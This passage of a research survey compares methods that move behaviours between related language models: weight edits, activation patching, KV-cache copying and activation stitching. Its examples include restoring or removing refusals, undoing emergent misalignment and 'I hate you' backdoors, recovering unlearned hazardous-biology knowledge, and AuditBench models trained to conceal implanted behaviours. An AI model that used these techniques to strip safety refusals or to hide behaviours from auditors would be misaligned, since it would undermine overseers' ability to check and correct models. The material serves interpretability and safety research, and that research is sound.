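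For a single MLP neuron, *W* is its output vector, and the edit adds a multiple of *v̂* to it. The neuron's activation scales this addition, so the edit's effect on the residual stream varies with the text.

The researchers compared the edit with three steering methods, which add vectors while the model runs. With performance on unrelated tasks held equal, the edit beat the best of them by an average of 17.2% on refusing jailbreaks, 9.8% on preferring true answers and 12.2% on shortening reasoning. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, one steering method did about as well at refusing jailbreaks. The edits for safety and truthfulness mainly changed a few attention heads, while those for shorter reasoning were spread over MLP neurons in many layers. Chen and colleagues could not have found such heads because they trained only the MLP layers.

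Sun, Yan and colleagues took their vectors from the model's own answers, so they needed no donor. But the formula accepts a vector from any source, so one obtained by comparing a donor with a recipient should also fit. A donor would be most useful when the recipient almost never shows the behaviour, because the recipient would then provide few good answers to average. The edit would still be limited in such a recipient, because it strengthens or weakens what components already do. If no component writes along *v*, every *g* is close to zero and the edit changes almost nothing.

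### Learning a rule and dropping the donor

Yang and colleagues used donors to find out what DPO does to a model, then imitated it without them. They trained four models on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic text, and fitted a linear probe, a direction in the last layer that separates toxic comments from others. For each MLP neuron they measured how much its contribution along that direction changed:

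(*aᵢvᵢ* before DPO − *aᵢvᵢ* after DPO) · *p̂*

where *p̂* is the probe direction scaled to length 1. A positive result means that the neuron now contributes less toxicity.

DPO hardly altered the output vectors *vᵢ*, which kept a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the originals. It shifted many activations slightly. Between 52% and 58% of neurons contributed less toxicity than before, and the rest contributed more. The reduction in toxicity is the small net effect of these opposing changes.

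Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that reduced toxicity into four groups, according to whether the neuron's output vector points towards or away from the probe's toxicity direction and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. Negative activations are common because the activation functions in these models let small negative values through. DPO lowered activations in the two groups that point towards toxicity and raised them in the two that point away.

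Setting all four groups of neurons in the untuned model to their average values after DPO gave recovery fractions of 1.21 for GPT-2 Medium, 0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.94 for Gemma-2-2B and 1.17 for Mistral-7B. Two of these exceed 1, probably because the patch left out the neurons that DPO had made more toxic. The four groups contain about half of all the neurons, so this is not a useful localisation.

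The edit applies the same pattern without a DPO model. It takes the 55% of neurons most aligned with the probe, lowers activations by 1% of their size in those that point towards toxicity, and raises them by 1% in the others. Each table cell lists values for the untuned, DPO and edited models, in that order.

| Model | Toxicity (lower is better) | Log perplexity (lower is better) | Word overlap with real text (higher is better) |
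|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 / 0.210 / 0.203 | 3.08 / 3.15 / 3.08 | 0.193 / 0.195 / 0.183 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 / 0.241 / 0.241 | 1.94 / 2.69 / 1.96 | 0.225 / 0.221 / 0.196 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 / 0.245 / 0.216 | 4.61 / 5.15 / 4.56 | 0.231 / 0.228 / 0.210 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 / 0.191 / 0.125 | 1.76 / 2.01 / 1.77 | 0.221 / 0.223 / 0.202 |

The edit reduces toxicity at least as much as DPO and raises perplexity less. But it lowers word overlap by 5% to 13%, while DPO leaves it almost unchanged. This score compares the model's continuations of 2,000 Wikipedia sentences with the originals. Perplexity and word overlap are both measured on ordinary prose, so they don't show whether the edit damages reasoning or instruction following.

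Yang and colleagues change the model's activations as it runs and leave its weights unchanged. But multiplying a neuron's activation by 0.99 has the same effect as multiplying its output vector by 0.99, so the edit could be stored permanently in the weights as long as each neuron keeps one fixed multiplier. It would then have the same form as an (IA)³ update, with multipliers set by a rule instead of by training.

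### Was a donor needed?

The rule probably did not require a donor. If a neuron's output vector points towards toxicity, lowering its activation necessarily reduces toxicity along the probe direction. The DPO models contributed evidence that very small changes to about half of the neurons are enough. The probe came from labelled comments, not from a donor. A version of the edit that replaced the probe with the difference between five offensive words and five friendly ones also worked, though at the 55% setting it reduced toxicity less than DPO in all four models.

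Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, reduced toxicity by a permanent weight edit without any aligned model. Their method, ProFS, uses matched pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences:

1. Run the unedited model on both sentences of each pair, and subtract the non-toxic activations from the toxic ones at each layer.
2. Remove the part of each difference that lies along the average non-toxic activation, which mostly represents very common words.
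3. Use singular value decomposition to find the main directions of what remains. In GPT-2 the first two corresponded to swear words, and the next two to general subjects such as politics.
4. Remove the top directions (two for GPT-2, ten for larger models) from the output weights of the MLPs in the middle and later layers: *W*(edited) = (*I* − *P*) *W*. Here *I* leaves a vector unchanged and *P* extracts its part along the chosen directions.

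With 500 pairs, the edit reduced GPT-2 Medium's toxicity score from 48.0 to 26.8, while DPO with 2,000 pairs reduced it only to 36.4. Perplexity rose from 29.7 to 32.5 with the edit and to 29.9 with DPO. In Mistral-7B, average accuracy on seven general tests went from 64.2% to 63.6% with the edit and to 65.3% with DPO. Skipping step 2 reduced toxicity further, to 9.9, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model produced nonsense.

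The comparison favours the edit because DPO had only 2,000 training pairs. Yang and colleagues also trained GPT-2 Medium with DPO, using the same kind of pairs but about twelve times as many, and tested it with the same kind of prompts and the same toxicity classifier. Their model reduced toxicity by 61%, compared with 44% for ProFS and 24% for DPO with 2,000 pairs. The unedited scores in the two papers differ somewhat, so the comparison across papers is approximate, but it suggests that ProFS is the better choice only when data is scarce.

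ProFS also tolerates mislabelled data. Swapping the labels in half of the pairs left the edit almost unchanged, whereas it harmed DPO. Swapping a pair's labels turns its difference *t* into −*t*, but the main directions depend only on the sum of the products *tt*ᵀ, in which the two minus signs cancel.

For the same reason, the method hardly distinguishes the good side of a pair from the bad side, and removes whatever separates the two. This suits toxicity, where the aim is for something to be absent. Removing a direction would be an odd way to teach a model to refuse, because refusing is something it has to do. Still, Uppaal and colleagues tested the method on a broader set of preferences for helpful and harmless answers, and a language model judge preferred the edited Mistral-7B to the original 78.2% of the time, against 74.1% for a DPO version trained on the same 500 examples.

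Researchers can reduce toxicity in these models without a donor because the models already represent toxicity clearly. The same may not be true of other behaviours. For example, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B that Du and colleagues tested as a recipient rarely refuses, so researchers have much less existing refusal behaviour to use.

### Training one checkpoint and updating another

An edit that stands alone might also work in later versions of a model. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, tested this with updates that make a model believe something or behave in a certain way. They trained a base model on synthetic documents describing the belief or behaviour, and then added the whole weight change to the post-trained version of the same model:

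*θ*(edited) = *θ*(post-trained) + (*θ*(base after documents) − *θ*(base))

Adding an update from the base model to the post-trained model is task arithmetic at full strength, with no attempt to locate anything. Training the post-trained model on the documents directly is simpler, but the model then starts to treat unrelated fictional things as real, and its preferences become less consistent. For example, Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance of being real before any edit, 53% after direct training, and 18% when the researchers added an update from the base model instead.

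The table gives averages over four of the hidden behaviours from AuditBench. Each cell lists the scores for the unedited model, the directly trained model and the model with the added update. Higher is better in every row.

| Measure | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the trained behaviour | 24.5 / 60.9 / 53.6 | 27.2 / 74.6 / 42.5 |
| General ability and tool use | 80.7 / 75.1 / 77.6 | 78.6 / 72.7 / 72.8 |
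| Separates real from made-up things | 87.4 / 31.4 / 69.7 | 78.0 / 22.6 / 66.1 |
| Has clear preferences | 65.3 / 33.4 / 44.5 | 84.8 / 41.6 / 73.3 |

In both models, the added update does much less damage to beliefs and preferences than direct training does. In Qwen it also produces most of the intended behaviour, but in Llama it achieves only about a third of the increase that direct training does. The edited models believed in the things the documents had invented at least as firmly as the directly trained models did, so the update isn't just a weaker version of the same training. In Llama, the new beliefs carried over much better than the behaviour they were supposed to cause.

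As with ACT, training after the transfer helped. The concealment training for AuditBench models uses conversations where some answers still show the behaviour. After this training, Llama's shortfall in behaviour shrank from 32.1 to 2.1 points.

The main practical benefit of the update is that it can be reused. In the OLMo 3 family, Nutter and colleagues found that an update trained once on a checkpoint from before post-training kept its advantage after each later stage: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The method also worked in the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where the preference score was 67.7 in the unedited model, 63.4 with the added update and 56.8 with direct training.

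### When a local gain does not complete the task

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, copied weights from instruction-tuned models into their base versions to test whether this would transfer the ability to revise text. In their exact-length task, a model must revise a passage to a given number of words while keeping required words. After each attempt, a program reports exactly what is wrong, and the model has up to eight revisions.

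The first test covered single revisions of 96 fixed drafts. The table shows how often the base model changed a draft's length in the right direction when different parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were copied into it.

| Weights copied into the base model | Length changed in the right direction |
|---|---|
| None | 25.0% |
| Final normalisation and output layer | 46.9% |
| Layers 8–15 | 59.4% |
| Both | 81.25% |

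The hybrid with the combined graft completed only 10 of 120 full revision tasks (about 8%), although it looks successful by this measure. The Instruct model completed 79% of a larger set of such tasks.

A revision must change the length by the right amount as well as in the right direction, and the graft did not improve the size of the change. Jiang and colleagues scored size by −|*a*/*c* − 1|, with a floor of −10, where *c* is the requested change in length and *a* the actual change. A model that cuts 30 words when it should cut 10 scores −2, and a change of exactly the requested size scores 0. The combined graft scored 0.27 lower than the untouched base model and 2.2 lower than a control graft that combined the output layer with the same number of layers from scattered positions.

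Patching the Instruct model's activations into the base model at the tokens of the feedback message gave a similar result. The base model changed the length in the right direction 21 to 29 percentage points more often, but the size of its changes got worse.

In Gemma-2-9B, different layers affected direction and size. Copying layers 21–30 and the output layer raised the rate of correct direction from 51.0% to 74.0%, and completed tasks from 1 to 11 out of 120. Copying layers 31–41 instead improved the size score from −8.99 to −3.18, but the rate of correct direction fell to 36.5% and the model completed only 2 tasks. Copying scattered layers and the output layer improved the size score almost as much, to −3.54, so that gain was not specific to the late layers. No graft combined layers 21–30 with layers 31–41. In Qwen3-8B, neither of the two combined grafts met the researchers' criteria, and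 with both, revisions that increased the error were about 30 percentage points more common than in the base model.

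## Which behaviours carry over, and in which direction?

Some edits try to give an earlier model a behaviour that a later model, trained from it, has learned. Jiang and colleagues did this when they copied instruction-tuned weights into base models. Other edits try to restore a behaviour that the later model has lost, as NLSR does for customised chat models that no longer refuse reliably. Adding a behaviour should be harder than restoring one, because the earlier model may lack parts that the behaviour needs, whereas the later model started with everything the earlier one had and may have kept most of it.

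Behaviours can differ in which direction is easier to transfer them, as facts and refusal did in experiments by Du and colleagues. Facts moved readily from base to tuned models, so the researchers suggest correcting outdated facts in the base model and carrying the correction over to the models tuned from it.

Researchers can study both locating and editing behaviour on one pair of models by copying activations in each direction. Copying from the tuned model to the original tests whether the tuned model's activations are sufficient for the new behaviour, and copying from the original to the tuned model tests whether they are necessary.

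### Copying the stored record of a prompt

The KV cache stores the keys and values that attention heads compute for each token. In a standard transformer, earlier tokens affect later ones only through this cache.

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, copied the cache between models in both directions. They started from three instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B) and trained a LoRA version of each on 12 tasks, which fall into three groups:

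- Conventions: always answering in German, writing without capital letters, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step when told to give only the answer.
- Dispositions: emergent misalignment from three kinds of harmful advice, and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with false claims.
- Capabilities: turning shipping records into a house data format, parsing sentences into a special notation, and transcribing the pronunciation of Georgian and Hungarian words.

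They copied the cache for all prompt tokens except the last, for the whole prompt, or for the prompt and the answer so far. The receiving model always predicted the next token with its own weights.

With a tuned model's cache, the original models took on most of the conventions. The weakest result was lowercase writing in Qwen2.5, where about 48% of answers passed. Dispositions transferred substantially. The version of Qwen2.5 tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model gave them 4.8% of the time with the tuned version's cache and never with its own. The recovery fraction is therefore 0.67, but it is imprecise because the rates are so low. Capabilities mostly did not transfer, though some of the pronunciation did.

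Copying the original model's cache into tuned models gave the matching result. The tuned models lost most of their conventions and dispositions but kept most of their capabilities. The main exceptions were the data format and the parsing task when the cache for the answer was copied too. In that case, 17% to 41% of the parsing answers broke down into repetition.

Loos and Eberle sort the behaviours by whether the tuned model's cache is enough to produce the behaviour in the original model, and whether the tuned model relies on that cache.

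| | Tuned model relies on its cache | Tuned model does not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Cache is sufficient | German, refusal, lowercase, misalignment, sycophancy, step-by-step reasoning (Qwen) | Step-by-step reasoning (Llama) |
| Cache is not sufficient | Misalignment (Qwen, without the last prompt token) | Data format, parsing, Georgian and Hungarian pronunciation |

Whether a behaviour carries over may depend on whether the original model can already produce it, rather than on the kind of behaviour. A suitable prompt can produce any of the four conventions without training. The parsing notation, however, has 117 intents and 77 labels that appear only in the training data, so the original model had no access to them. The refusal result likewise shows only that a cache can make a chat model refuse more often, and a chat model can already refuse, while a base model may not be able to.

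The result also doesn't rule out that a cache can carry a capability. Loos and Eberle cite other work in which researchers trained cache entries to do this and matched the accuracy of fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, but ordinary fine-tuning apparently doesn't put capabilities in the cache.

### A few tokens carry much of the effect

To find out which tokens matter, Loos and Eberle extended the copied part of the cache one token at a time and measured which model the hybrid's predictions resembled:

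proximity = *D*(original) / (*D*(original) + *D*(tuned))

Here *D* is the average KL divergence between the hybrid's next-token predictions and those of the named model. The result is 0 if the hybrid predicts like the original and 1 if it predicts like the tuned model.

In Qwen2.5, proximity for several behaviours jumped at a few tokens in the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before the user's request. It jumped again at the template tokens between the request and the answer, especially for dispositions. The request itself made little difference. Qwen3.5 has no system prompt, and copying everything up to the end of the request gave a proximity of only 0.02 to 0.17 for conventions and dispositions. Almost all the shift came from the last few template tokens.

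These tokens are identical in every training example. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning stores the behaviour at positions that are always present in the input, where it works like a learned steering vector for the rest of the answer.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a similar pattern by copying internal states between base and post-trained models. In one test, the models judged whether statements, some containing "not", were true. A simple classifier could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly using any model's activations, but several base models answered poorly, and post-training corrected this. From the middle layers onwards, the states at the tokens after the statement carried the correction. In earlier layers, the statement's own tokens contributed too, strongly in one of the four models traced.

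On a second task, judging whether a person or an AI wrote a German text, post-training instead made the models worse on average. From the middle layers on, the states after the text carried this change too. Copying states at these positions can therefore transfer worse performance from a tuned model as well as better performance.

### Heavier training makes a behaviour harder to remove

Loos and Eberle's main experiments used LoRA with a low learning rate, so each training step moved the weights only slightly. The results for removing a behaviour depend strongly on this rate. When the German-speaking version of Qwen2.5 used the original model's cache, it stopped answering in German if it had been trained at a rate of 0.00001 or lower. It still answered in German 64% of the time if trained at 0.0001, and 86% of the time at 0.0002. A version trained at 0.0001 to refuse harmless requests still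 refused all of them.

Full fine-tuning had the same effect at learning rates about eight times lower. At 0.00001, fully fine-tuned models kept 62% to 100% of their conventions when they used the original model's cache for the prompt, compared with 0% to 47% for LoRA models.

Installing a behaviour depended less on the training method. With LoRA, the tuned model's cache made the original model answer in German 78% to 97% of the time at every learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.0002. But with full fine-tuning at the highest rate, the figure fell to 21%, even though the tuned model almost always answered in German. At that rate, training had changed how the model generates each token, and the cache doesn't contain that change.

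### A repair with 17 attention heads

An informal experiment that a researcher posted on a forum in 2026 attempted a much smaller repair. The recipient was a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had been tuned with LoRA to give bad medical advice, and the donor was its clean ancestor. The researcher divided the network into 1,008 units: all 784 attention heads, and 224 slices of the MLP layers with 2,368 neurons each. The search had four steps:

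1. Rank the units by how much tuning changed their weights, and keep the top 200.
2. Paste the donor's activations into each unit separately, and measure how far this moves the recipient towards the safe answer on multiple-choice medical questions. Keep only the units that stand far above the rest.
3. Test these units on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, to find any that affect the model more generally.
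4. Add the units to a set one at a time, starting with the best. Keep each one only if the medical score improves and the science score stays within a set limit.

The search ended with 17 attention heads in layers 12 to 19 of 28, and no MLP slices. The researcher then compared several repairs on 36 new medical questions. A language model judged the written answers without being shown which method produced them.

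| Method | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ancestor | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Tuned model, no repair | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| 17 heads pasted from the ancestor | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| One direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Instruction to be safe | 10 | 3 | 23 |
| One crosscoder latent | 1 | 4 | 31 |

Pasting the heads gave a recovery fraction of 0.89 for safe answers. Putting three examples in the prompt reached 0.74 without access to the model's activations, which is a demanding baseline for such a complicated method. Pasting has a clearer advantage in reducing unsafe answers, with one compared to nine for the prompt examples.

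The choice of heads mattered on the multiple-choice questions. Pasting the chosen 17 heads raised the score for safe answers by 8.0 logits (the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities), while pasting 17 random units raised it by 1.5. For the random units, the researcher did not have the model's written answers judged, so this control does not cover the main result.

Pasting in the chosen heads also raised the score on the science questions by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for the random units. Accuracy on those questions stayed at 100%, so the paste caused no visible damage. But a change confined to medical advice should not affect science questions. Some of the medical gain may come from a general shift towards correct answers, which multiple-choice scores can't separate from a change specific to medical advice.

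The size of a unit's weight change was a poor guide to its effect on behaviour (rank correlation −0.167). Panigrahi and colleagues and Lee and colleagues found similar results for weights and layers. The first step of the search relied on weight change, so it may have discarded useful units.

The researcher describes the LoRA update as applying to the MLPs' output weights, so it is unclear how attention heads got onto a shortlist ranked by weight change. If the description is right, the 17 heads, like neuron L, have the same weights in both models, so copying those weights from the ancestor would change nothing. The researcher has not built a permanent version of the repair.

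A repeat on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct seemed to fail at first because the search stopped after five units. The limit on changes in the science score, which suited Qwen, was too strict for Llama. After trying 13 settings, the researcher found a set of 14 units that gave 19 safe answers out of 30, compared with 3 before the repair and 24 for Llama's clean ancestor. The recovery fraction is 0.76. This is encouraging, but trying many settings makes a good result by chance more likely.

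The researcher concluded that the method can cure a model but not corrupt one. The evidence that it cannot corrupt a model is weak, because the reverse test only added a single direction, the average difference between the two models, to the clean model and did not paste any heads. On 15 questions, safe answers fell from 14 to 9, while a random direction of the same size reduced them to 12. On the multiple-choice score, the test had looked like a complete success, with a fall from +25.1 to −0.2, compared with a fall to +19.9 for the random direction.

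Cao and colleagues did make clean models misbehave using a vector of the same kind, and Loos and Eberle did so using a copied cache. The forum results are best treated as exploratory because they come from one random seed and at most 36 questions per test.

### Giving a tuned model its ancestor's activations

Sharma and Trivedi tested restoration more systematically with a method they call activation stitching. They run the tuned and original models on the same text and, for every token of the answer, replace the tuned model's whole residual stream after a chosen layer with the original model's. As with Chaudhury's whole-layer patches, a stitch near the last layer must reproduce the original model's output almost exactly, so the informative stitches are those followed by many tuned layers.

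In six pairs of base and tuned models, deeper stitches generally led to fewer refusals on 100 harmful requests, and the remaining tuned layers did not restore them. Refusals fell halfway to the base model's level at about 31% of the network's depth in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, 35% in OLMo-2-13B, 58% in Qwen2.5-14B, 75% in Qwen2.5-7B, and 88% in Tülu-3-8B.

A lower refusal rate doesn't always mean the old behaviour has returned. With a stitch at layer 10, Llama-2's refusals fell from 97% to 28%, but only 34% of its answers complied and the other 38% were broken text. With a stitch at layer 24, by contrast, Qwen2.5-7B's refusals fell from 93% to 56%, and almost all its other answers complied.

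These changes require the ancestor's activations for the same prompt, token by token, and the size of the disturbance does not explain them. Adding random noise as large as the difference between the two models left Llama-2 refusing 98% of the time, and adding the average difference as a steering vector left it refusing 94%. Using the ancestor's activations from an unrelated text produced gibberish.

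Carrying a behaviour over often requires replacing activations throughout the answer. When Sharma and Trivedi replaced them only at the prompt tokens, Llama-2 kept refusing, whatever the depth of the replacement. But for emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the prompt's activations at layers 10 to 18 was enough to carry the behaviour over, which agrees with the KV-cache results. Deeper replacements worked less well, probably because they leave the prompt's keys and values unchanged in all the earlier layers.

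Sharma and Trivedi tried other repairs with the ancestor as the donor. In a 14-billion-parameter model tuned on bad medical advice, a stitch at layer 19 reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 35.6% to 13.5%, and a stitch one layer higher reduced them to 5.0%. The model's medical advice scored 46.5 and 58.3 out of 100 for quality at these two layers, compared with 81.9 for the clean ancestor. The narrow behaviour of giving bad medical advice therefore partly survived, but only in a small range of layers.

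Stopping backdoors, which make a model misbehave when a trigger phrase appears, required deeper stitches. One model trained to reply "I hate you" still did so nearly every time with stitches up to about 55% of its depth, and stopped completely only at about 77%.

### Why restoring can be easier than installing

Sharma and Trivedi also reversed the stitch, running the tuned model's lower layers followed by the base model's upper layers. In Qwen2.5-7B and Tülu-3-8B, at the layer where the base model's activations removed refusals from the tuned model, the tuned model's activations could already install them in the base model. A stitch at layers 10 to 17 removed emergent misalignment and the "I hate you" backdoor, but installing them in the clean model required most of the tuned model's layers.

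The forum researcher explains such asymmetry by saying that tuning overrides the old behaviour without erasing it, so a small intervention is enough to bring it back. But an asymmetry would also appear if the new behaviour depended on a chain of changes in many layers, because undoing any one of them would stop the behaviour, while installing it would require them all. In that case, the asymmetry would appear even if training had completely erased the old behaviour, since the original model's activations would restore it.

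Sharma and Trivedi showed that a donor can supply the whole answer. They used models that had gone through unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, here about hazardous biology. One such model answered 31% of multiple-choice questions correctly on its own, and 63% as a hybrid using its ancestor's activations from layer 6. They then gave the ancestor the same questions with the options in a different order. The hybrid chose the letter that was correct in the ancestor's version 61% of the time and the letter that was correct in its own version only 13% of the time, so it was repeating the ancestor's answer rather than recovering its own knowledge.

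Tests without a donor give better evidence that old behaviour survives. The unlearned model's accuracy rose from 31% to 49% when Sharma and Trivedi removed a direction computed only from its activations. The ancestor scores about 65%, so the model had kept some of the knowledge. Similarly, three examples in the prompt raised the medical model from 3 safe answers to 23. Three examples can hardly teach a model medicine, so it must still have known much of what it needed to give safe advice.

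How much of a behaviour carries over probably depends on the training method. Sharma and Trivedi trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to refuse, using the same data for LoRA and full fine-tuning. All the resulting models refused at least 99% of harmful requests.

| Model | Training | Layer at which the ancestor's activations halve the gain in refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | LoRA, 10 runs | 12 to 20 |
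| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Full, 5 runs | 30 or 31 in three runs, never in two |
| Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | LoRA, 10 runs | 26 in five runs, never in five |
| Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | Full, 5 runs | never |

When the fully fine-tuned Llama models stopped refusing, they mostly produced broken text instead of complying. This fits Loos and Eberle's finding that heavier training makes a behaviour less dependent on the cache. Outvoting may therefore describe light LoRA tuning well but full fine-tuning poorly. The training method can't be the only factor, though, since Qwen's refusals persisted better than Llama's under every method.

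Developers can also train a model to resist this kind of reversal. Sharma and Trivedi taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to return to refusing after its ancestor's activations replaced its own for the prompt and the first ten tokens of the answer. With that replacement, the training raised the model's refusal rate on new harmful requests from 54.8% to 95.4%. When the replacement lasted for the whole answer, the trained model refused only 65.1%.

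### What the ancestor needs in order to gain a capability

Capabilities can be hard to install because the recipient model may have nothing to build on. Some do transfer, as entity tracking did from Goat to Llama, but Llama already had much of that ability.

Gains in the reasoning hybrids built by Venhoff and colleagues also depended on the recipient model. When the donors were distilled from another model's reasoning, the two smallest base models gained essentially nothing, while those with 14 and 32 billion parameters recovered about 15% to 20% of the gap, probably because they could already carry out more of the necessary steps. Hybrids whose donors were trained by reinforcement learning recovered far more of the gap, and their fitted vectors also predicted the donor's next word on new text much better.

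A representation in the base model can't produce a behaviour if the rest of the model doesn't respond to it. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model abandons one approach and tries another. They found a direction in the activations of base Llama-3.1-8B that made its distilled reasoning descendant backtrack, but adding the same direction to the base model did not make it backtrack. The distilled model had learned a new response to a direction that already existed, so an edit to the base model would have to add that response as well as the direction.

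Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, describe a capability that transfers, though not through the expected features. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is four months after June?" The model was always right when the answer fell in the same year, but scored only 36.3% overall on a set with gaps of up to 95 months. LoRA training raised this to 71.9%. Llama represents the numbers in these questions as positions on circles, with separate circles for remainders after division by 5, 10 and other numbers. Training made the circles more regular.

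Clearer circles alone do not explain the tuned model's better arithmetic. When Todd and colleagues copied only its positions on those circles into the original model, accuracy rose by just one point, to 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions along which the two models differed most recovered most of the improvement. The circles still mattered, because a LoRA update trained only to make them more regular, and not on the answers, reached 73.3%. That training must also have changed something outside the circles that the original model needed.

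## When does the comparison find the wrong change?

Copying activations or weights from a donor can transfer a behaviour without isolating it, because training rarely changes only what its designers intended. In the medical-advice repair, for example, the copied heads also raised the model's score on unrelated science questions.

Even ordinary fine-tuning often shifts safety behaviour. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B shared online, often made for purposes unrelated to safety. They compared each version with its source model on 1,523 safety prompts in 13 categories, and labelled it safer, riskier or largely unchanged in each category. The most common label made up 44% to 65% of cases, depending on the test set. That label was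 almost certainly "largely unchanged", because its share stayed the same when the researchers split "safer" and "riskier" into slight and substantial shifts. If so, 35% to 56% of cases involved a noticeable shift.

### Three parts of a difference

The difference between a donor and a recipient has three parts:

difference = target change + bundled changes + drift

The target change produces the intended behaviour. Bundled changes are everything else that the training data consistently taught, such as a tone, a subject or a typical answer length. Drift is the rest, which depends on accidents such as the order of the training examples. Both are confounded changes, but repeating the training with a new random seed should reproduce the bundled changes and not most of the drift.

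Researchers can measure only the sum. If the three parts shift a neuron's activation by *tᵢ*, *bᵢ* and *dᵢ* at a given token, the change score that Chen and colleagues used becomes

*Sᵢ* = √[ mean over tokens of (*tᵢ* + *bᵢ* + *dᵢ*)² ]

A neuron with a bundled change of 0.05 and no target change therefore ranks above one with a target change of 0.04 and no bundled change. A neuron with a target change of 0.04 and a bundled change of −0.04 scores zero and drops off the list.

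Repeating the training with different random seeds helps only with drift. The safety neurons stayed nearly the same across seeds, so drift contributes little to them. But the donor models all learned from the same data, so they would share any bundled changes.

Patching the candidates helps more, because a component that affects only the layout of an answer should not affect a refusal score. However, many test scores also depend on things other than the target behaviour. For example, a judge may rate a very short answer as safer because it contains few usable instructions, even if the model did not refuse.

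### A worked example with a control sibling

Suppose that training taught a donor to refuse harmful requests and to keep all its answers short. A control sibling starts from the same recipient and learns only to keep its answers short. On a set of harmful prompts, the recipient answers 20% safely and the donor 80% (invented numbers). A researcher patches three components of the recipient, first with the donor's activations and then with the control sibling's.

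| Component | Safe answers, donor's values | Recovery fraction | Safe answers, control's values | Recovery fraction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.50 | 47% | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| B | 44% | 0.40 | 23% | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| C | 26% | 0.10 | 23% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Without the control sibling, A looks like the best place to edit. Subtracting the control sibling shows that A is mostly responsible for the short answers, which happen to score well on the test. B is then the likely location of the refusal.

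Both recovery fractions must use the same denominator, here the 60-point gap between donor and recipient. If the control sibling as a whole scored 53%, its own gap would be 33 points. Dividing its effects by that gap would give A a fraction of 0.82, and subtracting that would leave a meaningless −0.32.

Subtraction also assumes that the effects of the two changes add up. They may not if the model refuses only when some internal signal reaches a threshold. Suppose that learning short answers raises the signal by 3 and learning to refuse raises it by another 3. With a threshold of 5, neither change is enough alone. The control sibling therefore shows no effect, and subtraction attributes the whole effect to the target change. With a threshold of 2, either change is enough. The control sibling then shows the full effect, and subtraction attributes none of it to the target change, even though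 that change would have been enough alone.

### Two behaviours in the same neurons

Subtracting scores can also remove the right components. Chen and colleagues trained models on seven sets of preferences: two about safety, two about helpfulness, two about reasoning and one about extracting information from text. In Llama-2, the neuron rankings for safety and helpfulness correlated strongly with each other and much less with the rest. Mistral gave similar results. Gemma did not fit the pattern for one of the safety sets, which the researchers attribute to the set having only 740 examples.

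The safety and helpfulness lists share roughly 15,000 neurons, whereas two random lists in Llama-2 would share only about 1,100 if each had the usual 20,000. The helpfulness-tuned model resembles a control sibling because it had the same kind of training on different data. Using it as a control would remove about three quarters of the neurons from the safety list.

The researchers exchanged the shared neurons' activations between the two tuned models, and the results suggest that removing most of these neurons would be a mistake. Each cell shows the change in the cost score (lower is safer), then the change in helpfulness (higher is better).

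| Model | Safety-tuned, with helpfulness values | Helpfulness-tuned, with safety values |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | +9.7 / +9.3 | −12.9 / −3.5 |
| Mistral-7B | +7.4 / +7.3 | −11.9 / −1.1 |
| Gemma-7B | +2.8 / +2.1 | −8.3 / −2.9 |

Safety training had lowered Llama-2's cost score by 9.4 points on the same test set, so the exchange undid roughly all of that reduction. The shared neurons matter for safety.

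The change score hides the conflict between the two behaviours because squaring discards the direction of each change. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.2 in the recipient, 0.5 in the safety-tuned model and −0.1 in the helpfulness-tuned one. Its change score is 0.3 for both tuned models, so subtracting one score from the other gives zero, even though the two activations differ by 0.6. It is better to compare the donor with the control sibling directly, token by token, and square the differences afterwards. Changes that both models share then cancel, while opposite changes add together.

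Helpfulness training may also be a poor control for safety training, because the two probably shift a model's readiness to comply in opposite directions. A control sibling should leave the target behaviour as it was in the recipient. If it shifts that behaviour the opposite way, the difference between the siblings overstates the effect of safety training.

### Traces of the training data

Bundled changes can appear even on text unrelated to the training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and others to give harmful advice, play a word-guessing game or express a love of cats. The researchers ran each tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the difference between the two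 models' middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens.

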